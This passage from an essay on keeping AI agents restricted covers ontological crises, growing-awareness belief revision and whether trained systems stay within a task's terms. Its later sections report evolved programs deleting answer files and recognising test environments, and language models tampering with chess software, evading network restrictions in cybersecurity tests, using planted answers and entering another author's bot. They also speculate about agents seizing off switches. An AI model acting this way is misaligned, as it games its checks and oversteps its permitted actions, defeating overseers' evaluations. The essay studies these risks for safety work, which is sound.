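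Most practical models allow for some failures. Suppose that in this one each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the agent where it was. The first move must have succeeded, since the agent can no longer see the left end. It will see the right end after the third move only if the next two moves both succeed, so the probability that it doesn't is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. When it doesn't see the right end, the agent infers that either one of those two moves failed (with probability 0.95) or both did (0.05). It moves right once more, sees the right end, and concludes that only one move failed.

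One trip like this is not very unusual. But the agent gets the same surprise every time it makes the trip, and the probability of that happening ten times in a row is 0.19¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A person would have begun to doubt the length of the corridor long before the tenth trip. The agent cannot consider any other length, so it attributes each surprise to another failed move, though it still reaches its goal every time.

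The mistake would be harder to notice if the agent could also learn how often its moves fail. One move in four appears to fail, so the agent's estimate would approach 0.25. At that rate, ten surprises in a row have a probability of about 0.0003, several thousand times higher than before. It would still be odd that every trip had exactly one failure, but a model that treats failures as independent cannot represent that pattern. The estimate would also mislead anyone who used it for another purpose, such as deciding whether the agent's motor needed repair.

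The wrong model does more harm if the goal is the third cell. From the left end, the agent moves right twice and stops in the third of the five real cells. From the right end, it moves left once and stops in the fourth. It observes nothing unexpected on either trip. The agent thinks it has probably stopped in the same place both times, but an observer would see it stop in two different cells.

*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010), describes a real example of an unnoticed mistake. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls, so the plan could work as intended and still spread the disease. The doctors did not know how yellow fever spread, so they had no reason to suspect the water.

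A commenter in an online discussion of ontological crises argued more generally that an agent like the one in the corridor can never abandon its ontology if its designers state both its beliefs and its utility function in that ontology. The agent will either become more and more confused or, if its beliefs are flexible enough, model its new observations in the original terms. The utility function still applies either way, but it may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended.

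The agent with a fixed state space is confused in this sense, though only mildly. An agent with a fixed language might do better, because it could write a new model in the old terms. It could keep the four cells and add a hidden switch to the third. The first move right from that cell would turn the switch on and leave the agent in place, and the second would move it to the fourth cell. Moves left would undo these steps in reverse order.

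This model makes the same predictions as one with five cells, and the agent would never be surprised again. If its goal were to reach the third cell, it would be equally satisfied in either of the two real cells that the model treats as one. AIXI-atomic does the same on a larger scale when it explains quantum effects as the output of an enormous computer made of classical atoms.

### How dangerous a crisis could be

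The comment replied to a safety researcher who had asked what would happen if methods like de Blanc's failed. The researcher imagined an agent that was supposed to maximise pleasure over time and then discovered relativity, in which the time that passes for people depends on how they move. Depending on how its goal changed, the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, forbid them to move, or do something much stranger. The researcher distinguished five outcomes:

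| Outcome of the crisis | Researcher's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is scrambled and it can't influence the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled but it can influence the result | People may notice the change | Very high |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | People would find the change hard to notice | Maximal |
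| Its utility function resembles the old one with a little noise | Some safety precautions may survive | High |

The first outcome is unlikely because the agent's own observations and reasoning probably led it to the new ontology. In the second outcome, the new utility function might depend on the exact positions of particles in a chaotic system. The agent couldn't steer the particles towards positions it preferred, so the researcher expected it to do nothing. The fourth outcome is the most dangerous because the agent's values have changed a lot but still look familiar enough that people might not intervene.

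Several readers doubted that a scrambled agent would do nothing. One pointed out that an advanced AI system may have built parts that pursue small goals of their own, such as a memory manager that normally serves the system's overall preferences. If those preferences no longer favoured any action over another, the memory manager might be all that was left to direct the system's behaviour, and it could continue to act coherently. The reader thought designers could count on a quiet shutdown only if they had arranged for one.

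Another reader argued that an agent with little influence over its utility would have reason to gather resources and look for more influence. Someone else gave the example of an agent that cares only about moving one speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets some very unlikely condition. It might still take over the universe in case such a planet exists. The researcher answered that the second outcome requires influence to be impossible, not just difficult. A reader replied that an agent could never be sure of that, since its own hardware might be faulty. There was also some doubt that people would notice the third outcome, because an agent about as clever as a human would see the advantage of keeping its overseers happy.

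All of this is speculation about systems nobody had built, and one commenter was sceptical of analysing AI behaviour this way at all. The point about the memory manager seems most relevant to restricted agents, because only part of a real program depends on its ontology. When the agent in the corridor divides by zero, the part that tracks its location fails, but a separate routine that recharges its battery could keep working.

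The five outcomes describe agents whose utility functions change. A restricted agent's does not, but the two cases can look alike from outside. The agent that stops in the third cell on some trips and the fourth on others appears to have its original goal plus some noise. This matters little in a corridor, but people might also overlook such behavior in a system where it mattered more.

### Small worlds

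Decision theorists have run into the same difficulty with human beings. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. People who satisfy them act as if they assigned a probability to every state of the world and maximised expected utility. But Savage meant his theory only for what he called a small world. His son quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) as explaining that the theory suits the proverb "Look before you leap" rather than the opposite attitude, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it."

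In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Ken Binmore (2017) explains that people in a small world can work out in advance what they would believe after receiving any possible piece of information. If some of these beliefs contradict others, they adjust their first impressions until all of them are consistent. Savage's axioms describe the beliefs that result. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the axioms where nobody can do this beforehand.

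According to Binmore, a game is a small world almost by definition, so Savage's theory should work best for a chess engine. The corridor as described is also a small world, since it has only four cells and its designers could check every sequence of moves. But they would not learn from those checks that the real corridor had five cells.

Binmore also argues that a rational person in a large world can change their mind in ways Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Someone might think one event more likely than another, receive information that changes the set of states they consider, and then think the other event more likely. This would be a mistake in a small world, because they should have foreseen it. In a large world they will have thought carefully only about the events that seemed likely, so they would be foolish not to think again when something else happens. Nobody blames Isaac Newton for not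 considering that speeds close to that of light don't add up in the ordinary way.

Bayes' rule can't bring new possibilities into consideration. If people who follow it are certain that either X or Y is true, they will remain certain whatever they learn, so a third possibility they think of later gets a probability of zero. Theories of growing awareness are attempts to describe how people should revise their beliefs in such cases.

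### What stays fixed when awareness grows

Karni and Vierø construct the possible states from a list of acts and a list of consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every act. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9, including the original four. If they discover a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two according to which consequence the new act would have.

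In this theory, when the set of states grows, people still rank gambles over the old consequences as they did before, and the old states keep their relative probabilities. Suppose four states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discovery of a new consequence adds five states with a total probability of 0.2. The original four then have probabilities of 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism because ordinary Bayesian learning rules out states and raises the probabilities of the rest proportionally, whereas here new states are added and the probabilities of the old ones fall proportionally.

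The theory doesn't specify the 0.2 or the utility of the new consequence. Karni and Vierø reply to the first point that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's initial probabilities either. That is fair, but the gap is a bigger problem for designers who want to know how an agent will behave after a discovery, because everything new about its behaviour depends on numbers the theory doesn't determine.

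The rule would still be an attractive way to let a restricted agent learn a little, because the agent would keep its old preferences. But the rule needs some of the old states to remain possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out some old states. In the corridor, however, discovering a fifth cell rules out every state with four cells, so no relative probabilities are left to preserve. De Blanc's method can handle this case because it looks for similar states and does not need any old state to remain possible.

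Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that even the relative probabilities may reasonably change. They imagine you wondering what your local cinema will show tonight. The film will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realise that the language might be easy or difficult, which matters because your French and German are poor. You think the owner is rather simple-minded and so likely to choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than it did.

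Suppose, for example, that you first gave thrillers and comedies a probability of 0.5 each. You now think the language will be easy with probability 0.8, and that an easy film is a thriller with probability 0.7 and a difficult one with probability 0.3. The probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept thrillers and comedies equally likely. Your opinion of each film also changes, because the value of a French thriller now depends on a property you had not considered.

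This splitting of old possibilities into finer ones is called refinement. An agent can also discover a possibility that the old list left out, and Steele and Stefánsson find counterexamples there as well. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not thought of, that they may be planning you a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than it did before.

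A defender might say that each example contains two events. First you become aware of the new possibility, and the old relative probabilities stay the same. Then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second event would be strange, spontaneous learning with nothing to justify it. Joe Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two different stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can give a rule for the second.

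Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, under which the old probabilities stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. When possibilities only split, one of the old ones is always true, so this rule is no weaker than the original and the cinema example counts against it too. They leave open whether it holds for expansion. They conclude that people whose awareness grows need not hold any part of their old beliefs fixed, although their new beliefs must still obey the laws of probability.

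If they are right, rationality alone won't guarantee that an agent keeps the beliefs its designers gave it once it can add new possibilities. Designers might still require it to keep those beliefs, just as they might impose a fixed ontology, but they would have to justify the requirement on safety grounds and accept that the agent would sometimes reason badly.

### Leaving room for something else

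Some theories of growing awareness add a catch-all, a proposition that means "something not on this list", so that they don't have to replace the list of possibilities. A restricted agent could use a catch-all as an alarm. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts with a probability of 0.001 that its description is wrong in some way, and assumes that if it is wrong, each trip will produce a surprise with probability 0.5. After five surprises in a row, the probability of the catch-all rises to about 0.11, and after ten it is about 0.94.

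Steele and Stefánsson object that people who use a catch-all don't know how to specify its content, so it is unclear why it is useful or whether it even makes sense. The alarm has the same problem, because its designers had to invent the figure of 0.5 for a possibility they could not describe. A different figure would make the alarm go off earlier or later. The agent also can't plan with the catch-all, which contains no cells, moves or utilities.

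It could still stop and ask for help, which may be enough for a restricted agent. The alarm depends on surprises, so it would work for trips to the right end but not to the third cell. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson note that people can't control what they fail to think of but seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. Designers could use that knowledge by giving an agent a higher initial probability for the catch-all in unfamiliar surroundings.

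### Value drift or conflict

Once an agent is allowed to learn new concepts, its designers have to decide how those concepts may affect its goal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who with Nate Soares proved the theorem about agents that strip resources from regions they don't care about, has described a dilemma for an agent that gains a large amount of new understanding. If the agent fully integrates this understanding into its thinking, its values will change. If it keeps the understanding separate, the understanding comes with a second agency whose aims conflict with the agent's own.

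The first half of the dilemma rests on the same kind of ambiguity as the corridor example. An agent's values are expressed in a language. When new understanding changes that language, there may be several ways to translate the old values into the new one. The agent has to choose one, as it would in the corridor if its goal were the third of four cells.

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons for the second half. The parts of a mind that use an idea without understanding it can't check that the advice they get from it is neutral, much as a patient can't easily check a surgeon's advice. A search for solutions to very hard problems is also likely to find programs that are good at acquiring understanding in general, and such programs may be agents themselves. Solomonoff induction could find any understanding that its fixed language can express, but that understanding would not be part of the thinking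 of the people who ran it, and might work against them.

In this argument, "values" covers almost any way in which part of a mind exerts control, and Benson-Tilsen says that the argument's statements are deliberately sweeping. The argument seems too strong for some kinds of learning. A chess engine that discovers a new type of sacrifice understands more, but the definition of checkmate stays the same, and the discovery consists entirely of positions and moves. The dilemma is more convincing when the new knowledge does not fit the old terms, as when an agent that thinks in atoms learns quantum mechanics.

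Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent could keep using its old language to decide which actions to take. The agent could freely use its new understanding to propose actions, but it would take one only if the consequences had an unambiguous meaning in the old language. A commenter elsewhere similarly suggested that an agent might build whatever models it needed but assign value only in terms of its original concepts. The commenter thought that people do something like this, and that it might explain some of our confusion about moral philosophy.

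De Blanc's map shows how such a rule might work. Suppose the agent's goal is the third of four cells, and it then learns that there are actually five. The fourth of the five matches the old third cell almost perfectly, so the agent may go there. The middle cell matches it only half the time, so the agent rejects any plan that ends there. The rule keeps the agent away from cases that its old terms don't clearly cover, though it doesn't establish what the designers meant.

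A clear meaning in the old language does not guarantee a good result. "No ants in the beds" meant the same thing before and after doctors understood yellow fever, so the rule would detect the harm only if it could somehow take into account the dangers revealed by the new understanding.

The old language might also lose control over time. *Ah Motiva 2*, a later essay by Benson-Tilsen, compares this to a parliament that cannot understand a new technology. If the technology is powerful enough, the people who do understand it can move power elsewhere, and they have no reason to give it back. Parliament might try to ban the technology, but if it is a new way of thinking, the officials enforcing the ban would have to understand it well enough to recognise it. The essay concludes that values about decision-making last only if they can incorporate new ways of thinking.

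The comparison works best for a mind in which many parts already have their own aims. Designers of a restricted agent could try to avoid building such parts and require every action to be approved using the old ontology, however capable the rest of the system became. The agent would then reject any plan whose consequences it could not clearly describe in its old terms, including many good plans. A factory controller of this kind could learn a new branch of chemistry and never be allowed to use it.

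## Whether trained problem-solvers stay within the task's terms

The agent in the corridor and the factory controller start with a description that somebody wrote. Most AI systems today have no such description. Their developers choose a neural network, a set of problems and a way of scoring the answers, but nobody chooses which variables the system's internal model includes. Training produces whatever model raises the score. If a trained system never deals with anything beyond its task, the cause must be its training, the information it receives or the actions available to it.

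### From hard problems to the outside world

In 2023 an alignment researcher argued informally that a system trained only on abstract problems might come to care about the real world. The argument has four steps:

1. Hard problems reward planning about one's own thinking.
2. General methods of planning are easier for training to find than methods that fit a single task.
3. The training problems carry evidence about the world that produced them, so a capable general method will probably model that world.
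4. A general planner that models the world may come to care about it.

The researcher was fairly confident of the first step but called the other three speculative because they depend on the details of the problem and the training.

Multiplying two large numbers takes no planning, because a fixed procedure always works. But mathematicians trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem have to decide which ideas to spend another month on, so they choose thoughts for their consequences, even though a finished proof is checked only for whether each line is valid. They also plan ordinary actions, such as writing things down or talking to a colleague. The researcher expected that, on hard enough problems, an AI system would do better if it planned its thoughts, whether or not it planned anything else.

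A participant in another online discussion defended a similar view by comparing research to a video game. Both offer many possible moves, each move changes the later options, and it often becomes clear only later whether a move was good. A system that invents new concepts would therefore have to learn from experience which thoughts are useful. For example, a system helping to design microscopes might notice a link between lenses and some branch of geometry, make learning that geometry a temporary goal, and reread a textbook. The participant thought that such a system would, by default, also see that controlling its own off switch would be useful. Skilful thinking alone would not be enough for this, because the system must first know that it has an off switch.

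The middle steps are meant to supply this knowledge. A system that handles many kinds of problem can reuse general methods, such as rules for when to give up on one approach and try another. Training might find one general planner and apply it to everything, and this planner would not necessarily aim at exactly the task. The researcher compared this to breeding animals to solve problems. The animals would use their general intelligence to solve them, but would also want other things. The researcher thought this comparison was poor for most AI systems, because training selects them more directly for performance.

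A trained problem-solver gets evidence about the world from which problems it is given. If the task is to describe photographs, the right answer depends on how people describe things. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on people, but a system with limited capacity still benefits from knowing which theorems it is likely to be given, and the best explanation of why those theorems come up involves mathematicians and the world they live in. AIXI could similarly learn about its opponents from their chess moves. A system would probably learn nothing of this sort from arithmetic, since one short procedure covers every case.

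To illustrate the last step, the researcher imagined an AI mathematician that comes to pursue something abstract, such as keeping its options open or a kind of beauty it has learned from mathematics. Applied outside mathematics, this would be a goal about the real world. The system would probably prove theorems slightly less well than one that cared only about theorems, but it might be simpler and so easier to reach through training. Benson-Tilsen's dilemma also predicts that new understanding can bring new aims, though for different reasons.

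### What gradient descent removes

The researcher also gave a reason to doubt the last step. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its internal numbers that improve its answers. If a taste for beauty makes the AI mathematician's proofs worse, each change will tend to weaken that taste. Gradient descent also adjusts every part of the network at once, whereas breeders select whole animals, so it leaves less room for parts that don't help with the task.

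The same reasoning applies to language models that learn to predict the next word of a text. A model might give up some accuracy now to steer the text towards something easier to predict. Training would correct this, because it penalises the lost accuracy and does not reward the later benefit. This was one of the researcher's main reasons for not worrying much about the methods of 2023, which mostly trained systems to predict text or to act for short periods in simulations. The argument applies to fewer systems now that companies sell models that work on long tasks by themselves. The researcher expected long practical tasks to require planning about the real world over the full length of the task.

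Gradient descent also corrects only what affects the score. If a network has an extra aim that doesn't change its answers on any training problem, training pushes against that aim only because it takes up capacity. The researcher noted that an agent with long-term aims might comply with its trainers for as long as compliance kept it in use, so good behaviour during training is weak evidence about what the agent wants.

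One reader asked what kind of planning the argument had in mind, and doubted that choosing thoughts partly for their real-world consequences was dangerous in itself. The researcher replied that the scope of a system's planning follows the scope of its task. Exploring space requires trade-offs over a large part of the world, while proving a theorem might require planning over a long time but perhaps not over any physical region. This is encouraging for designers of restricted agents, but slightly at odds with the argument's fourth step, in which the planner's scope grows beyond the task. Whether that happens depends on how much simpler a wide-ranging planner is than a narrow one and on how closely training fits the planner to its problems, and the argument provides no way to estimate either.

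### The dispute over Go

Go makes the disagreement more concrete because the task is so narrow and the training so intense. A participant in a discussion of AI risk claimed that DeepMind's AlphaGo could become far more superhuman without caring about atoms. On this view, AlphaGo plays an abstract game, and the program has no reason to stop somebody from unplugging the computer halfway through, because that happens in our world and not in the game.

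The participant recognised a weakness in this argument. Training rewards whatever wins in a particular program on particular hardware, which may differ from good play in the abstract game. If the program has a bug, the system may learn to exploit it. But the participant expected such exploits to resemble short circuits and involve no model of the universe. Another comment predicted that if endless training led AlphaZero to do anything strange, it would stumble on moves that crash the program long before it found a way to break out into the rest of the computer. Both might take more training than anyone would carry out.

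A critic distinguished three situations in which a system might be said not to care about atoms:

- It cannot form hypotheses about anything physical.
- It can reason about physics but doesn't know that its game runs on a computer in a larger world.
- It knows this but values only what happens in the game.

The critic thought a system that could not conceive of physical things would be much safer, though less useful. A system that could conceive of them would be safe only while people kept the computer secret from it, and it might be cleverer than they were. Once it knew about the computer, it would have reason to seize more hardware, like the indifferent chess program.

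The critic is right about any planner that models how hardware affects its play, but this doesn't show that AlphaGo is such a planner. People are safe from AlphaGo because it has no such model and can only place stones.

Another contributor argued that a trained system might know about its hardware without acting on that knowledge. Suppose developers train one network both to play Go and to predict how changes to its code would affect its play. It would learn which changes help but might never try to make them, because training taught it to choose moves, not changes. The contributor suggested an experiment with a "cheat" button. In one mode, the network sees a position and a move and predicts the result, and pressing the button always leads to a win. In the other mode, the network chooses a move, and pressing the button has no effect on the result. The network would learn from making predictions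 that the button leads to a win, but training would never reward it for pressing the button.

The contributor was unsure whether such a network would learn to press the button, and nobody in the discussion had run the experiment. If pressing it wasted a turn, training would discourage it. If pressing it carried no penalty, whether the network learned to do so would depend on how much the two modes shared inside the network. The contributor thought developers could probably prevent the habit by ensuring that training feedback never depends on the button. Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, relies on the same idea.

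Even if all this is right about Go, people want systems for broader tasks. The participant who commented on crashes asked how far a task could be opened up before a system trained on it lost its focus, and how general a system people could build by combining narrow ones. The participant who compared research to a video game was pessimistic about combining them. This participant had learned from inventing devices in a team that a part that considers only its own small problem may miss the best solution. Sometimes the best answer to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, and sometimes the customer needed something else. A part that pursues the overall aim, however, is no longer narrow. This seems a fair description of invention, but engineers also successfully divide up plenty of work, including much of circuit design.

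### Evolved programs that broke their surroundings

Historical cases give some evidence about which tricks come first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman and colleagues, collects anecdotes about systems that researchers improved by random variation and selection. One comes from a 1997 artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board with no edges. Most programs used ordinary search, but one was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move.

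The network encoded its moves in a way that allowed extremely large coordinates. It evolved to open with a very distant move, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. This is the real case behind the hypothetical story about AlphaZero and its computer's memory.

The network needed no information about its opponents' memory, because selection favoured networks that made the distant move, just as the simple learner that kept an average for each action came to assign a high value to computing power. But the encoding had to allow distant moves. Evolution could never have found the trick if the network had chosen from a list of the squares near the existing pieces.

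Other programs in the collection had more room to act. In one experiment, researchers scored evolved programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, which caused the scoring method to give full marks to it and the others. In another project, evolution was supposed to find control software for stopping aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and it almost immediately found near-perfect solutions. These applied so much force that the value was too large for the computer to store and was sometimes recorded as zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing.

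One researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop reproducing when they met them. They had evolved to exploit one regularity in how their problems were produced, as the 2023 argument predicts for capable systems, but they had nothing like a model of the researcher.

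The anecdotes so far favour the optimist about AlphaGo, because the systems exploited their implementations through crashes and short cuts, and none of them needed a theory of the outside world. But the evolved systems were very simple, so the anecdotes are weak evidence of what a more capable system would do. A short cut can also have real effects outside the task, since someone had to replace those text files.

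### Chess through a computer terminal

A language model already has a theory of the outside world. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which covers operating systems and cheating as well as chess, and it can produce any text. One commenter argued that a chess engine is a poor guide to other systems because its inputs and outputs, unlike a language model's, limit what it could ever learn to value. A model that knew most of what people have written and was trained relentlessly never to lose at chess could use much of the world to achieve that. Another commenter replied that such a model would avoid losing by never starting a game. Similarly, one program that learned to play video games paused Tetris to avoid losing.

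Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a less extreme version of this comparison in 2025. It asked language models, seven of them according to TIME, to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any of them. The researchers gave the models a text box for notes, which showed some of their reasoning. The models entered their moves through a command line (Fortune, 2025), which also let them run other commands on the same computer.

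Some models cheated at chess by getting their moves from a chess engine or tampering with the software that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, both designed to reason at length before they answer, tried this without being prompted. The slightly older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it only after researchers prompted them. The attempts often failed. López notes in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that only o1-preview won this way, in 6% of games.

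Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) quotes some of o1-preview's notes. When the model was losing, it wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". A chess engine has the rules and the goal built into its program, but o1-preview received them as a sentence in English and had to work out which actions the sentence allowed.

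This is also the basis of the best objection to the study. A critic in an online discussion argued that changing a game file is often innocent. Programmers do it to see how an engine behaves when it is losing, and players do it to practise winning from a good position. The models' instructions included an invitation to look around before starting, but no mention of a tournament or of measuring chess skill. A model that knew it could not beat Stockfish by ordinary play might reasonably have concluded that it was facing a lateral-thinking puzzle.

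A member of Palisade accepted that there was some ambiguity but thought most people would still call it cheating, because chess has well-known rules and the models know them. The group had also tried other instructions, including some without the invitation to look around, and o3, a later OpenAI model, still interfered with the game. Several models never interfered under the standard instructions, which is hard to explain if those instructions clearly allowed it, though weaker models may just not have thought of it. The Palisade member also warned against attributing lasting ambitions to the models, whose motives seemed mostly short-term.

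The critic is probably right that the study is weak evidence about the models' character. It is better evidence about restriction, because the models' behaviour went beyond positions and legal moves, whether or not it was wrong.

| System | Information it receives | Actions open to it | How it left the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess engine | The position and the clock | Legal moves | No action allows it |
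| Evolved tic-tac-toe player | The board | Moves at almost any distance | Made opponents run out of memory |
| Evolved programs scored against stored answers | Test inputs | Whatever the computer let a program do | Deleted the answers |
| Language model playing Stockfish | Instructions, files and the results of commands | Any command the terminal accepted | Used an engine or tampered with the game |

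The range of actions matters in every row. Broad knowledge also matters because it changes how a system finds its tricks. The evolved systems tried huge numbers of variations, whereas o1-preview could read about its situation and think of a workaround during a single game.

### Later tests

Tests in 2026 found that newer, much more capable models also leave the bounds of their tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. All five sometimes cheated, which the institute defined as breaking a stated rule or going outside what the task allowed in order to reach the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes models that looked up answers online, got around network restrictions or attacked systems unrelated to the task. On one test, which a setup error had made unsolvable,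 a model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems.

More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute concluded that the differences between models came mainly from how developers had trained them. This fits the 2023 argument's emphasis on what training selects for. It also suggests that a broad set of actions makes cheating possible but not inevitable, and that developers can change how often it happens. Booth (2026), in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, reported on a study of one promising training technique that discourages cheating.

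CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, plants a ready-made answer in each task and records whether the model uses it. The tasks fall into ten categories, including mathematics, programming and professional work. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain game tasks but on every knowledge-work task, such as writing reports. A model that respects the terms of a game may therefore not respect the terms of other work, perhaps because games have clearer rules.

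The test does not explicitly forbid using the planted answers, so the objection to the chess study also applies here. The objection is less convincing in at least one case. A version of Anthropic's Claude Opus had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

OpenAI had reported a much better result for Astra on its own test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release announcement, describes difficult or impossible tasks that tempt a model to go beyond its authorised target. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI removed the safeguards it uses in its products, and Astra never did. One critic of the announcement doubted that this showed better alignment, partly because Astra might have recognised the test. The organisms that stopped reproducing in the test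 environment show that recognising a test doesn't take much sophistication. CheatBench's result for Astra also suggests that good behaviour on OpenAI's test does not carry over to all other tasks, although the two tests measure different things.

StarSkirmish, an informal contest in the autumn of 2026, included both a narrow player and a broad one. Language models have an hour to write a program, called a bot, that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The bots then fight each other, and a bot wins by destroying all of its opponent's buildings. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* reports that Astra, after repeated losses to bots written by people, downloaded the leading human-written bot, Stardust, and entered it instead of its own. The organiser restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. A few hours later, he said Astra's own bot was beating some of the top programs.

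IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) notes that people disagreed about whether this was rule-breaking or resourcefulness. Stardust played StarCraft by moving its units around the map and had no way to look for a better player after losing a match. Astra could find one because it had a programming environment and an internet connection.

### What a general agent has to model

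A chess engine can be ignorant of computers because it pursues one goal in one small world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned an accurate model of that environment, whatever its design or training. This limits how far designers can preserve such ignorance as they make an agent more general.

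The environment in the theorem has a finite set of states, and the agent always knows the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to pursue it. A simple goal is to bring about a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple ones, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is n.

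The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door half the time, so P is 0.5. If the robot handles goals with up to 101 subgoals at a failure rate of 0.1, an estimate of P based on its behaviour is off by at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate falls between roughly 0.43 and 0.57. If the robot could handle at most 11 subgoals, the error could be as large as 0.24.

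The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In the door example, the robot might have to push the door 100 times and choose in advance between "the door opens at most 40 times" and "the door opens more than 40 times". The second outcome has a probability of about 0.97, so a robot that chose the first would succeed only about 3% of the time. That is far below what its failure rate allows, so it has to choose the second. If the limit is 60 instead of 40, it has to choose "at most 60". An observer can work out roughly how often the door opens by varying the limit and noting where the robot changes its choice.

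The length of the goals matters more than the agent's reliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate satisfies the same bound of 0.075 if it can do so for goals with up to 901 subgoals. But the bound is weak for rare events. If the door jams permanently once in a thousand pushes, the bound for 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times the probability of a jam, so the robot could behave as though the door never jammed.

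Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the environment fairly accurately, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A separate theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal even if its choices imply no bounds on the environment's transition probabilities. This exception doesn't cover Boxed Myopic AI, which plans over an episode of many steps. If the main theorem's other conditions held, an agent that could pursue many goals within an episode would need a model of the room.

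The "world model" in the theorem covers only the states and transitions in which the agent's goals are defined. If those states are chess positions, an agent that can reach any kind of position on request must have learned how the pieces move, but the theorem doesn't require it to know about computers. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains the information in this model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

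The simple learner that came to value computing power doesn't contradict the theorem either. The theorem applies only to agents that are competent at many goals, and this learner pursued just one, winning. An agent that narrow can learn effective behavior without a model of why it works.

The result is encouraging for designers who want a restricted agent only if the agent's goals stay inside a small environment. An assistant that must book travel, run experiments and write software works in an environment that includes computers, and to achieve a wide range of such goals it would probably need a model of how computers behave. The theorem assumes that the agent observes its whole environment, which no agent in the real world does, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't see. But it would be surprising if a harder environment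 required less knowledge. Designers of broad agents therefore can't rely on the agents' ignorance of computers, and would have to use confinement or an altered planning world.

The method for recovering a model might help with altered planning, because designers could use it to see what an agent has learned about computing power. However, its questions to the agent refer to particular states, so someone must already have a list of the states and a way to express goals in terms of them. The method estimates probabilities within a known ontology and would not identify the diamonds in an unfamiliar one.

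Breadth can also come from the range of conditions in which an agent has to work. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. A chess program that always runs on the same machine can treat its own speed as fixed. A program that had to play well on anything from a phone to a data centre, and to decide how long to think, would benefit from learning how computing power affects its chances of winning.

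## Whether a restricted agent counts as goal-directed

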